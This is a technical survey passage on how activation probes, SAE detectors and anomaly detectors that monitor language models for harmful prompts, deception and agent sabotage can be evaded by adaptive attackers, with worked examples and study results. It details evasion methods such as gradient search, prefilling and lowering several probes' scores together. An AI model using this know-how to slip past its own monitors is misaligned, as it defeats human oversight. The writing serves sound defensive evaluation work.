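In a simple example, activations have two coordinates, (x₁, x₂), and the model encodes harmfulness in x₁ at layer 20. Layer 21 cancels x₁ and adds three times its value to x₂, so the activation becomes (0, x₂ + 3x₁). The layer-20 probe has weights (1, 0) and the layer-21 probe has weights (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is zero. An edit that lowers x₁ by 1 at layer 20 lowers the layer-20 score by 1 and the layer-21 score by 3. The gradient of the layer-21 score with respect to the layer-20 activation is (3, 1), which has a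 cosine similarity of 0.95 with the layer-20 probe's weights.

The layers between two probes can also undo an edit's effect on the score. For example, a rewording might lower the last token's score at layer 10 by 4 but leave most of the words describing the request unchanged. Layers 11 to 20 can then copy information about the request from those words to the last token and raise its score again.

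The cosine between weight vectors can't distinguish these cases. Comparing the two probes' gradients at the same earlier layer, as in the example, works better, but the most reliable test is to alter inputs to evade one layer's probe and score them with the probes at all the other layers.

### Layer-by-layer transfer in an image classifier

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tested transfer between layers on ResNet152, an image network they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The result is old and concerns images, but it is still the most direct measurement of this kind of transfer. They froze the network and trained a linear probe at each of its layers, numbered 0 to 53, to identify the object in an image. They then altered 512 images to fool the probe at a single layer, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and recorded every probe's accuracy on the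 altered images. They repeated this for several layers, including 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53.

Each attack reduced the targeted probe's accuracy to zero, but the altered images mainly fooled probes at nearby layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe a rough split between early, middle and late layers, with little transfer from one group to another.

A ResNet also adds each block's output to a running activation, so a shift at layer 10 reaches layer 43, but it may not matter there. A probe's weights pick out a direction that predicts the label, and later layers may compute their answer mostly from other directions. If so, pushing the activation along the probe's direction changes the probe's prediction but has little effect on what later layers compute.

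Late-layer alterations probably fail to fool early probes for a different reason. Changes of 8/255 may still be small compared with the early probes' margins, but the network can amplify them as they pass through it. If each layer enlarged the relevant part of a shift by 10%, that part would be about 117 times as large after 50 layers.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to use this pattern as a defence. They combined the probes at many layers with a rule called CrossMax. It subtracts each probe's highest class score from all of that probe's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across probes, and then takes the third-highest score for each class. This prevents a single fooled probe from determining the outcome. They also fed the network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions.

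The reported robust accuracy, meaning the share of images classified correctly under attack, was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. In the reported breakdown of the CIFAR-10 figure, using multiple resolutions gave about 40%, combining layers added only about 10 points, and combining three such networks added about 20 more.

### The re-evaluation of the layer ensemble

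Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence from its published code and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. They tested 100 images from each dataset, with the same limit of 8/255.

| Test | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, the standard bundle | 61.8% | 47.9% |
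| Attacks adapted to the defence | 10.9% | 13.6% |

They attribute the gap to gradient masking, in which a defence's scores vary so erratically with the input that the gradient no longer points towards nearby evading inputs. A search that follows the gradient then fails, although such inputs exist. Both the random noise and CrossMax had that effect in this defence.

In one check, the researchers rebuilt the classifier's last layer so that every image was certain to have an evading version nearby, then ran the original evaluation on the modified classifier. A sound evaluation would have found an evading version every time, but this one did so only 60% of the time. In another check, they altered images to evade a copy of the defence that averaged the layers' scores. When they gave those images to the real defence, its robust accuracy fell by about a third. The defence had seemed stronger than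 it was partly because it was hard to attack directly, and transferring images from a simpler copy avoided that difficulty.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the first version of the re-evaluation had a bug that let its changes add up over 20 rounds to as much as 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from their corrected version. Fort reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the self-ensemble that uses all 54 layers, which is better than 13.6% but still less than half of the original claim.

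Fort also argues that some of the successful alterations shouldn't count as failures of the defence. When he showed a lecture audience two altered pictures and a short list of labels, most people chose the same wrong label as the model. If an alteration makes a house look like a road to people too, it has changed what the picture shows. This is a fair point, but two pictures are too few to establish how often this happens.

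The layer-by-layer measurement still holds. Every search in that experiment reached its target, so gradient masking wasn't protecting the attacked probe. The two results are compatible because they concern different attackers. An image altered against layer 10 alone may well not fool the probe at layer 43, but an attacker who searches against both layers can find an image that fools both.

### Disagreement between layers as a warning sign

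Fort and Lakshminarayanan also altered 128 images to change the network's final output. Accuracy fell sharply only at the last few layers, and the probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only there. Activations in the middle of the network still resembled those for the original object.

Probes for simple concepts show the same pattern in CLIP, an image encoder. When small pixel changes made a classifier built on CLIP label a lemon as a tomato, the "sphere" probe at layer 11 responded increasingly strongly, while those at layers 0 and 6 hardly changed. Changes that made the classifier label a lemon as a banana did not affect the "yellow" probe at any layer, presumably because both fruits are yellow. These are preliminary observations on a few images, without measured error rates.

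A defender could use disagreement between probes at different layers as a signal. Suppose a probe at layer 5 gives a prompt a 0.9 probability of being harmful and a probe at layer 30 gives it 0.2. If the two probabilities differ by more than 0.5 on only 1% of harmless prompts, a gap of 0.7 is suspicious, and the defender can flag the prompt without deciding which probe is right.

Flagging inputs on which an early and a late probe disagree works against an attacker who has searched only against the model's output or the late probe, but not against one who knows about the early probe and lowers both scores. If both probes give the prompt 0.2, for example, the gap is zero, so the comparison misses the failure they share. When only one probe fails, a rule that flags whatever either probe flags would often catch the input anyway. The comparison therefore helps mainly when the early probe is too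 inaccurate to flag inputs on its own.

Harmless prompts can also produce a gap between early-layer and late-layer probe scores. Early layers have combined words with little of their context, so a question about killing a computer process may score high there and low later on. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that its probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. A detector that flags disagreement between probes will raise many false alarms unless its threshold is set on such prompts.

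### Safety probes across the depth of a language model

Liu, He and colleagues came closest to a layer-by-layer test on language models in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). They trained a small MLP probe at every layer of seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the activation of the prompt's last token. The harmful examples were 1,000 sexual image descriptions, and the harmless ones were 1,000 descriptions of home scenes.

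Liu and colleagues then reworded harmful prompts in 16 ways, such as adding a fictional framing before or after the request, and measured what share each layer's probe still flagged. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, early probes still caught prompts with text added at the front, but deeper ones missed many of them. Text added at the end mainly disturbed the middle layers. No layer was reliable against every rewording, and the researchers report that the layers rarely had the same weak spots.

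Neighbouring layers gave similar results, as expected given the residual stream. The researchers therefore ranked the layers by accuracy and kept a layer only if its pattern of detections differed enough from those of the layers already chosen. For Llama-3.1-8B, this left layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 out of 32. Their detector, Sentinel, is a small classifier that reads the activations from all the chosen layers together.

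The rewordings were fixed in advance, not found by searching against a particular probe, so they don't measure transfer. They do show that probes at different depths can miss different prompts even when nobody is targeting the probes. Because the training data were narrow, a probe that learned to separate sexual descriptions from home scenes may partly be detecting the topic, and the layers may differ in how they represent the topic rather than the harm.

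Liu and colleagues also measured how far the edits moved the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, rewording the meaning of a prompt lowered the cosine similarity between its original and altered activations to between 0.7 and 0.8 from the earliest layers. The similarity stayed in that range through the middle layers and fell below 0.6 after layer 25 of 28. Unlike in the image experiments, the shift is already large when it enters the network, because an edit to a prompt replaces whole words. Early-layer probes on a language model may therefore lack the protection that early layers had in ResNet152.

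In the adaptive test, the attacker knew Sentinel's layers, weights and threshold. The attacker evaded a version that read only one layer on every prompt, after 13.1 search steps on average. The full version was harder to evade, but the attack's success rate still reached 58%. Liu and colleagues explain the difference by noting that edits that lowered the score at an early layer often raised it at a deeper one.

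The abstract's claim of over 94% detection accuracy "under adversarial attacks" is hard to reconcile with the 58% attack success rate. The true rate could be lower, though, because the search optimized only for a lower Sentinel score, and some of the successful prompts may no longer have drawn a harmful reply.

Liu and colleagues also report that every attempt failed when the attacker had to keep the altered prompt's activations close to the original prompt's. A real attacker has no reason to accept this restriction, because the defender never receives the original prompt and so can't check how far the activations have moved from it.

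Jahed and Alouani (2026), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections*, found that a single input could make the probes at all five monitored layers of a prompt-injection detector fail. This shows shared failure rather than transfer, because the search for the input involved every probe.

As of October 2026, no language-model counterpart to the ResNet152 experiment appears to have been published. It would require altering prompts to evade one layer's probe at a time, then scoring those that still draw a harmful reply with the probes at every other layer, at matched false-positive rates. Without this measurement, a defender who spaces probes widely through a language model is relying on results from image models, on rewordings that targeted no probe, and on a geometric argument that is strong only for neighbouring layers.

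### Probes at different positions in the prompt

A probe's token position matters as well as its layer. Many probes, including Liu and colleagues', read only the last token of the prompt, because the model has processed the rest of the prompt by then. This makes them sensitive to where an edit falls. Averaged over all layers, text added before the request moved the last token's activation by a cosine distance of about 0.09, compared with about 0.47 for text added after it. The figures were nearly the same for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

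The defender can control that last position. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) appends a fixed 29-token reminder to every prompt and applies a linear probe to the activation at the reminder's final token, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. The user can no longer choose which token the probe reads, though their text still influences the activation because the model computes it from all the preceding tokens.

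Alternatively, a probe can score many token positions and pool the results. For example, it might score every token and flag the prompt if any score exceeds 3. If only three tokens exceed that threshold, with scores of 8, 6 and 5, the attacker has to lower all three to evade the probe, whereas evading a last-token probe requires lowering only one score. This may not triple the attacker's work, because tokens in one prompt share context and a single edit near the beginning can change the activations of every token after it. Scores at different positions can therefore fall together, much as scores at neighbouring layers do.

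### Probes that read the prompt and probes that read the reply

Position matters most at the boundary between the prompt and the reply. A token's activation never depends on later tokens, so a probe on the prompt has its final score before the reply begins. If a conversation turns harmful only in the model's answer, the prompt probe misses it because the harmful text comes after the tokens it covers, not because its score was pushed below the threshold.

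Some interfaces also let a user write the opening words of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. These words have no effect on a probe's score if it reads the last token before the reply. They do affect the score of a probe that reads the latest token available, but that probe may have had no training examples that end in a half-written answer.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) compared four defences that act on activations, and a baseline with no defence, across seven models and five kinds of attack. It originally concluded that checks at prompt time fail against prefilling and that a probe on the first few tokens of the reply closes this gap. The paper's second version carries a notice withdrawing support for these results because of errors in the evaluation code, so the comparison doesn't establish how much a reply probe would help.

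Mitra maintains a theoretical argument that doesn't depend on the experiments. If any defence decides whether to intervene by checking if the activation at one layer lies in a region typical of harmless text, an attacker who can place the activation inside that region will pass the check. This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't establish how hard it is to find an input that places the activation there. Mitra says the argument holds whether the defence checks once or at every generated token. It also applies to a linear probe on the reply, because the probe classifies a region of activations as harmless.

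A better reason to expect reply probes to fail on different inputs than prompt probes do is that the attacker has less control over the reply. The attacker can word the prompt freely but can influence the reply only through the model, and the reply has to contain the harmful output the attacker needs, at positions the reply probe reads. The two probes are still not independent, because the reply's activations also depend on the prompt. An altered prompt could shift them, for instance by asking for the answer in an unusual format.

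Running the probe on the reply has its own drawbacks. The probe can't flag a harmful answer until the model has begun to write it, so the developer must either hold back the text for a moment or accept that the user will see part of it. A long reply also gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm. A probe that flagged each harmless token independently with a probability of 0.01% would flag about 5% of harmless 500-token replies. Real scores on neighbouring tokens are correlated, which lowers that figure, but the developer still has to calibrate the threshold on whole replies rather than single tokens.

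## Non-linear and sparse-autoencoder detectors

A developer can also keep the layer and change the type of probe. MLP probes, attention probes and probes on sparse-autoencoder features compute scores from activations in different ways, so one may flag an input that another misses. But probes at the same layer all use the same activations, which limits how independent their errors can be.

### How each probe computes its score

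An MLP probe has several hidden units. Each one computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and replaces a negative result with zero. The probe then adds up the units' outputs, each with its own weight:

s = v₁·max(0, w₁·h + b₁) + … + vₙ·max(0, wₙ·h + bₙ) + c

Without the ReLU function, max(0, x), the formula would reduce to a linear probe. ReLU makes each hidden unit affect the score on only one side of its own hyperplane, so the probe's boundary can bend wherever it meets one of these hyperplanes. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has about 4,100 parameters, while an MLP probe with 256 hidden units has about a million.

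An MLP probe behaves exactly like a linear probe within any region where the same units have positive outputs. Its weight vector there is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over those units. The cosine calculation for two linear probes therefore still works for small displacements, but a larger displacement may move the activation into a region with a different weight vector.

An attention probe reads every token and learns which ones to count most. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, use a version with two weight vectors, θ_q and θ_v. If aₜ is the activation at token t, the score is

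s = Σ pₜ(θ_v·aₜ), where pₜ = exp(θ_q·aₜ) / Σ exp(θ_q·aᵤ)

and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens u. The shares pₜ are positive and add up to 1. Suppose a text has two tokens, with θ_v·a equal to 5 and −1 and θ_q·a equal to 2 and 0. The first token gets a share of 0.88, so the score is about 4.3, whereas a plain average would give 2. If the text had only one token, its share would be 1 and the probe would be linear. The score of a longer text can fall for two reasons: the value θ_v·a drops at an important token, or that token loses some of its share to others.

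An SAE probe first passes the activation through the encoder of a sparse autoencoder:

z = φ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

Each entry of z is a feature, and φ sets most of them to zero. It may be ReLU, or a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries. A decoder rebuilds the activation as W_dec·z + b_dec, and training makes the rebuilt version close to the original. This training uses no labels such as harmful and harmless. Labels come in afterwards, when the developer picks the k features whose averages differ most between the two classes and fits a linear probe to them:

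s = θ·z_k + b

Tyagi and Heimersheim kept 1,024 features, which on Gemma-2-9b they chose from 16,384. About 408 of those 16,384 are active at a typical token. They acknowledge that their selection method ignores the features' scales. A feature that averages 50 on harmful prompts and 45 on harmless ones would rank above one that averages 2 and 0, although the second may separate the classes much better.

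### The same activations with different boundaries

If an edit gave a harmful prompt exactly the same activation as some harmless prompt, every probe reading only that activation would give the two prompts the same score, whatever the probe's architecture.

Most evading inputs just move the activation across one probe's boundary. Whether the activation also crosses another probe's boundary depends on the shapes of both boundaries. A curved boundary can use combinations of coordinates that a linear one can't. For example, in the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, only the quadratic model could detect the two-pixel mark. An SAE probe can have less information than a linear probe, since the encoder loses some of the activation and the developer then discards most of the features.

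Comparisons between probe architectures often change more than the decision boundary. An attention probe reads all the tokens, so if it does better than a linear probe on the last token, the extra tokens may be responsible. To isolate the effect of the boundary, a researcher has to give both probes the same layers and tokens.

### From ReLU networks to linear classifiers, but not always back

Besides their theorem on linear separators, Charles and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no negative output weights. For these networks, the inputs that score at or below the threshold form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

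Suppose such a network classifies this convex region as harmful, with a harmful training example x_H inside the region and a harmless example x_S outside it. By the theorem, moving any flagged activation far enough in the direction x_S − x_H takes it out of the region. This holds for every network of this kind that classifies the two examples correctly.

The reason is that a convex region like this one consists of all the points that satisfy a list of conditions of the form u·x ≤ r. Since x_S is outside, it violates at least one condition that x_H satisfies, so

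u·x_S > r ≥ u·x_H

Therefore, u·(x_S − x_H) is positive. Each step in the direction x_S − x_H raises u·x by a fixed amount, so u·x eventually exceeds r from any starting point.

A linear probe flags every point on one side of a hyperplane, and this region is also convex. The same direction therefore works against every linear probe that classifies the two examples correctly.

The reverse can fail. Charles and colleagues illustrate this with three points, but the network printed in their appendix misclassifies two of them. A different network on the same points does show the effect. Let the harmful example be (0, −1) and the harmless ones (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The linear probe with the largest margin flags every activation whose second coordinate is negative. The ReLU network computes

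f(x) = max(0, x₁ − ½) + max(0, −x₁ − ½)

and flags every activation for which f is zero, meaning that the first coordinate lies between −½ and ½. Moving the harmful example straight up evades the linear probe after a distance of 1. It never evades the ReLU network, because the first coordinate stays at 0. Moving the example towards (1, 1) evades both detectors just after the halfway point.

In their old experiment on handwritten digits, changes made against linear classifiers transferred poorly to neural networks, which fits this pattern. Changes made against the networks fooled linear classifiers much more often than random changes did, but less often than changes made against other linear classifiers did.

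This suggests that an MLP probe could catch some inputs found against a linear probe, and that a linear probe would be less useful as a backup for an MLP probe. The theorem doesn't prove either claim for real probes. Trained MLP probes usually have both positive and negative output weights, so neither side of the boundary has to be convex. If the output weights were all positive and the probe flagged high scores, as most probes do, the convex region would be the harmless one. The theorem would then describe how to make harmless prompts set off the probe.

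The theorem also does not limit the distance or predict what a search would find. In the three-point example, the shortest way past the ReLU network is a sideways move of just over ½. This move leaves the second coordinate at −1, so the linear probe still flags the activation. Some direction works against both detectors, but the shortest change that evades either one does not evade the other.

### SAE features can change while the activation barely moves

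Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much changing a single token can alter a text's SAE features. They used two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B, all from 2024, with texts that included harmful requests, news headlines and film reviews.

They searched for ways to make a text's features either as different as possible from the original ones or similar to those of an unrelated text. For each aim, they tried changing many features at once and switching single chosen features on or off. They measured changes to many features by overlap, the share of the most active features that two texts have in common.

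Changing one token was usually enough to cut the overlap with the original text to roughly 20 to 30% and nearly double the overlap with the unrelated text, which had started below 30% in most of the tests. When the search targeted a single feature, it succeeded for over 60% of the chosen features, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch the feature off. It consistently failed only at switching on the features that were least active in the original text. Li and colleagues think many of these features are dead, meaning that no input activates them.

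Ordinary edits also disturbed the features, but less. When a language model replaced one word with a synonym, feature overlap with the original text fell to between 66 and 73%. None of these edits switched any of the chosen single features on or off.

To test whether the model's own activations had changed as much, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on them to detect one broad property of each set of texts, such as whether a request was harmful. On texts altered to disrupt the SAE features, the probes' miss rate rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. For harmful requests, it rose by 2.3 points on the smaller Gemma model, 0.8 on the larger one and 0 on Llama.

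For example, suppose an SAE keeps only the two largest of three features, and their values before this step are 5.0, 4.1 and 4.0. A slight shift in the activation changes them to 5.0, 4.0 and 4.2. The SAE now drops the second feature, so that feature's output falls from 4.1 to 0. If a probe uses only that feature, with a weight of 1, its score also falls by 4.1.

The same shift matters much less for a linear probe, because the probe's score changes in proportion to the shift, while a feature can disappear all at once. If the encoder's three weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, the smallest shift that causes these changes in the features has length √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22. The score of a linear probe with weights of length 1 can change by at most that much.

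An input that evades an SAE probe will therefore not necessarily evade a linear probe that reads the raw activation, even though both probes start from the same activation. A developer who already uses an SAE probe could add a linear one with almost no extra compute and would probably catch many such inputs.

Li and colleagues measured changes in SAE features but didn't fit an SAE probe, so the share of verdicts that would have flipped is unknown. A probe that spreads its weight over 1,024 features might still work after losing many of them. Li and colleagues also didn't measure how often the altered requests still got harmful answers, although they read some of the models' own summaries of the texts and found that the inserted tokens rarely appeared in the summaries. Their search targeted only the SAE, and they didn't test whether inputs found against a linear probe evade an SAE probe, or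 what happens when an attacker searches against both.

### Deception probes under changes of style

The other comparisons of architectures use shifts that nobody optimised against a probe. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) instructed Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. He trained probes to tell the two conditions apart, then added a style instruction, such as to answer like a pirate or in academic prose.

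The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Gemma 3 model | Linear probe, no added style | MLP probe, no added style | Linear probe, average over eight styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.485 |

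In Kumar's table, the MLP probe had almost nothing to gain on the original data. Kumar didn't test it on the eight styles, so the table can't show whether a curved boundary would have held up better. Two probes that both classify the original data nearly perfectly may still have very different boundaries where they saw no examples, and evading inputs may well fall there.

Adding four of the styles to a linear probe's training data raised its AUROC on the other four to 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the fragility comes from narrow training data. But he used a different layer of the 27B model in this second experiment, and the probe there already scored 0.921 on the four unseen styles without the extra training data. The extra data account for a gain of about 0.06, and most of the remaining improvement seems to come from the change of layer.

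The probes may also mostly detect the instruction to lie rather than deception itself. For the 4B and 27B models, Kumar looked separately at cases in which the model had been told to lie but gave the correct answer anyway, and the probe recognised these as reliably as real lies. An MLP probe trained on the same examples could learn the same shortcut.

### Unseen jailbreak methods

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, compared linear and non-linear probes on jailbreaks unseen in training. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 known methods and trained probes to predict from the prompt's last token whether an attempt would succeed. This differs from recognising a harmful request, since a failed jailbreak is just as harmful in intent. The five models they studied had between 3 and 8 billion parameters and mostly date from 2024.

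One study tested a linear probe, an MLP probe with 8 hidden units and a small transformer. When the test prompts came from methods that were also in the training data, accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two. The study then used only the ten most successful methods, leaving one out of training at a time. On the method left out, mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Ministral 8B, which had little safety training, was the only model on which all three kinds of probe generalised fairly well.

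Non-linearity evidently didn't solve the problem of unfamiliar jailbreaks. If three architectures all learn what made the training jailbreaks succeed, and a new method succeeds for other reasons, all three can miss it, even if no attacker searched for an input that evades them.

Kirch and colleagues also trained probes at one layer and applied them to activations from another. They report that non-linear probes are more robust to this change. Their results support this for the MLP probe, though its average advantage over the linear probe was only 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on the model. The transformer probe did worse than the linear probe on four of the five models, so more flexible probes are not generally more robust to a change of layer.

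### Training with very few harmful examples

A developer who discovers a new kind of misbehaviour may have only a few examples of it. Tyagi and Heimersheim used between 1 and 150 positive examples to train probes that detect either spam or dishonest answers. They trained linear, SAE and attention probes, and a simpler kind that compares an activation with each class's average.

With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) instead of only as many negatives as positives raised the AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, averaged over the five best probes. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain was close to zero. When the researchers applied the spam probes to text messages instead of emails, the benefit was doubtful even with few positive examples, because the AUROC rose by 0.012 but recall at a false-positive rate of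 1% fell by 3.1 percentage points.

These averages combine several architectures, which performed differently. Attention probes had a lower AUROC when negative examples far outnumbered positive ones, but often reached high recall on balanced data. When a language model wrote extra spam examples, SAE probes kept improving even with 10 or 20 times the original number, while the gains for linear probes tapered off.

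None of this makes one architecture a clear choice for robustness. The small number of training examples may matter more than the architecture. If a developer has three examples of sabotage and all of them involve deleting a file, every kind of probe can learn to detect file deletion. A linear probe, an SAE probe and an attention probe trained on those examples might all miss other kinds of sabotage.

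### Linear and MLP probes for sabotage by agents

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of boundaries. The researchers trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model had knowingly stated something false. They then tested the probes on AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task while working on an ordinary one. After each of the agent's steps, they inserted a question, such as whether it had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and scored the step by comparing the probe's output for the answers "yes" and "no".

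Two of their detectors differ mainly in the shape of the decision boundary. One averages the scores of six linear probes, each trained on a different layer, and the other does the same with MLP probes of 256 hidden units. Both use a single token's activations. Each average excludes layers where the probe fit the training data poorly, so the two detectors may sometimes use different layers.

On the open-weight model Kimi K3, the linear detector had a step-level AUROC of 0.89 and the MLP detector 0.94. Two other detectors, which combine information across many tokens and all six layers, reached 0.98. On the other larger models, the AUROCs of all four detectors were within 0.05 of one another.

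A curved boundary therefore helped on one model, and so did reading more activations. The detectors that read more activations were also more complex, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. In another test, on politically motivated falsehoods by models developed in China, all four detectors scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, so architecture made little difference there.

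The agents in the sabotage test were hiding a task from the user, but they weren't trying to produce activations that a probe would miss. A higher AUROC in this test therefore means better detection of ordinary sabotage, which may or may not come with better resistance to an attacker.

### Why natural shifts don't settle the matter

Testing a probe on a new style or an unfamiliar jailbreak uses inputs that weren't chosen to evade it, whereas an adaptive attacker keeps searching until an input works. If a probe catches 98% of the rewordings of a harmful prompt, and each rewording is an independent trial, the chance that at least one of 100 evades the probe is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real rewordings aren't independent, but the example shows how a probe can catch most inputs on average and still be insecure. Kumar notes that earlier researchers had reduced probes' recall to near zero by searching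 for inputs that evaded them, even though the probes had near-perfect scores on clean data.

AUROC also ignores how far activations lie from a probe's boundary, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Two probes can both reach 0.99 even if harmful activations lie ten times as far from one probe's boundary as from the other's. How hard a probe is to evade depends heavily on this distance and on how easily text edits can move the activation toward the boundary. None of the four studies of natural shifts measured either quantity.

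Those four studies also didn't measure transfer. They report each detector's average performance on a set of inputs, which isn't enough to tell whether two detectors miss the same ones. If a linear probe and an MLP probe each miss 10% of harmful prompts, they could share all of their misses or none. Of the experiments here, only Li and colleagues' SAE experiment altered inputs against one kind of representation and scored them with a probe on another.

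Running a search against every architecture would help, but a failed search against a non-linear probe is weak evidence of robustness. In the three-point example, the ReLU network's score is exactly zero at and around the harmful example, so its gradient there is also zero. A gradient-based search would have no direction to follow, even though an evading activation is only about ½ away. An inactive SAE feature also has zero gradient, so a search can miss a nearby change for the same reason.

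Gradient masking of this kind made the multi-layer image defence look stronger than it was, and inputs altered against a simpler copy of that defence helped to expose the problem. Evaluators should likewise test an MLP or SAE probe on inputs altered against a linear probe at the same layer, at matched false-positive rates, and count only the inputs that still produce the harmful output.

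## Anomaly detectors beside trained probes

Probes of every architecture are trained on labelled examples of harm, so they may miss kinds of harm absent from their training data. Developers fit an anomaly detector only to activations from ordinary use, and it flags any activation far from them. It may therefore catch an input that has evaded a probe, even if both read the same activation. But it will also flag harmless inputs that are unfamiliar and miss harmful ones that look ordinary.

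### The Mahalanobis distance

Plain distance from the average ordinary activation is a poor measure of strangeness, because ordinary activations vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Mahalanobis distance measures a shift relative to the usual variation in its direction:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average ordinary activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. If the coordinates vary independently, computing d means dividing each coordinate's deviation from its average by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. The detector flags the activation if d exceeds a threshold.

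Suppose activations have two independent coordinates, and ordinary ones are normally distributed with mean (0, 0) and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. A linear probe with weights (1, 0) flags any activation whose first coordinate exceeds 2.3. The anomaly detector flags any activation whose Mahalanobis distance from the mean exceeds 3. Each monitor then flags about 1.1% of harmless prompts. The table shows a harmful prompt at (4, 0) and three places where a rewording might move it.

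| Activation | Probe score | Mahalanobis distance | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | both |
| (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 | probe only |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 4.12 | anomaly detector only |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2.24 | neither |

For (1, 2), the distance is √((1/1)² + (2/0.5)²) = √17 ≈ 4.12. That rewording evades the probe but moves the second coordinate four standard deviations from its average. In Euclidean distance, (1, 2) is closer to the average than (2.5, 0).

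The probe passes every point whose first coordinate is below 2.3, which is an unbounded half-plane. The anomaly detector passes a bounded region, here an ellipse 6 units wide and 3 high. A system that flags whatever either monitor flags passes only the ellipse with its right-hand tip cut off. That region is smaller than the one either monitor passes alone, but the system's false-positive rate can be as high as the sum of the two monitors' rates.

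The point (1, 1) lies inside the remaining region. To flag it, the developer would have to lower the anomaly threshold below 2.24, which would make the detector flag about 8% of harmless prompts.

### From two dimensions to thousands

Each independent coordinate adds about 1 to the squared distance of an ordinary activation. With 4,096 coordinates, ordinary activations have distances near √4,096, or 64. If the coordinates are also normally distributed, the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 90, and a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts lies about 210 above the average. A typical prompt would have to move √210, or 14.5, standard deviations along a single direction to reach that threshold. A linear probe that reads that direction could flag a move of 2.3 standard deviations.

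The calculation shows why an anomaly detector can't simply replace a probe, even though real activations are neither independent nor exactly normal. Thousands of harmless fluctuations can hide a large shift in one direction. The detector is better at catching small shifts in many directions, or any shift in a direction that hardly varies in ordinary use.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the most informative anomalies appear in coordinates that normally vary little. Its detector takes the change in activation from one layer to the next and divides each coordinate's deviation by that coordinate's standard deviation. It ignores correlations between coordinates, which avoids estimating a full covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 coordinates.

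A developer can also reduce the activations to a few informative coordinates before measuring the distance. With 15 independent coordinates, a typical prompt would reach the 1% threshold by moving only about 4 standard deviations along one of them.

### The rebuilt JBShield

JBShield, a jailbreak detector from 2025, scores the last token's activation for harmful content and for signs of a jailbreak, each at a single layer. It flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds, so it passes more prompts than either score would alone, and an attacker has to lower only one of them.

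*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tested JBShield on Llama-3-8B against an attacker who knew the defence. In the strongest setting, the attacker's search started from 100 requests and produced 88 altered prompts, of which 47 (53.4%) succeeded.

Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), uses a refusal direction at each of three layers. This direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. At each layer, RTV computes the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation of each of the prompt's last five tokens, which gives a fingerprint of 15 numbers.

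RTV compares the fingerprint with two clusters, one fitted to 100 harmless prompts and the other to 100 plainly harmful requests. Its score is the smaller of the two Mahalanobis distances, so it flags only prompts that are far from both clusters. RTV therefore lets plainly harmful requests through, presumably because the model is expected to refuse them. A detector fitted only to ordinary use would have no second cluster to exempt these requests.

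With a threshold meant to give 5% false positives, RTV detected all 164 prompts that the researchers had altered to evade the original JBShield. With a threshold meant to give 1%, it detected 133 (81%). But the researchers had designed RTV after studying how these prompts affected the model's activations, so the test favours it. Using only the five numbers from one layer, RTV detected 97.6% of the prompts, which suggests that the other two layers added little against this attack.

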